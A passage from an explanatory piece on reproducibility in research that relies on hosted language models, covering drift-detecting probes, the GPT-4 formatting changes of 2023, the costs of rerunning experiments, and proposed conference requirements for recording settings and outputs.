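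Such probes would have caught much of what changed in GPT-4 in 2023. The June version added marks around its code, and when told to answer yes or no in square brackets, it capitalised the answer. Its success rate on that instruction fell from 99.5 to 0.5 percent. A format check would have flagged both changes at once and pointed to their cause. It would not detect wrong answers in the correct format, so the probes should include some questions with known answers.

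The computing cost of a drift record is small. Sending 200 probes ten times each, with 200 tokens in and 50 out, would cost about $2.40 at the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues used. Repeating whole experiments costs more, and the amount varies widely. Angermeir and colleagues paid $30 to $40 for 30 repetitions of each of four studies and about $450 for 15 repetitions of part of a fifth. Most of the work on a drift record would be for authors to write good probes and for reviewers to check that the script works. Reviewers may not do this well, since half of the 16 papers that had earned a badge for reusable code and data had material that was incomplete, broken or too poorly documented to use.

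The script also stops working when the provider shuts the model down. In the biomedical papers, the median time from publication to retirement was 538 days, so many readers would have only about a year and a half to use it. A record of the settings and raw outputs lasts longer and takes less work to produce. Conferences should require this record from every paper that depends on a hosted model, and ask for probes when the main claim is that one hosted model is better than another or has changed over time.
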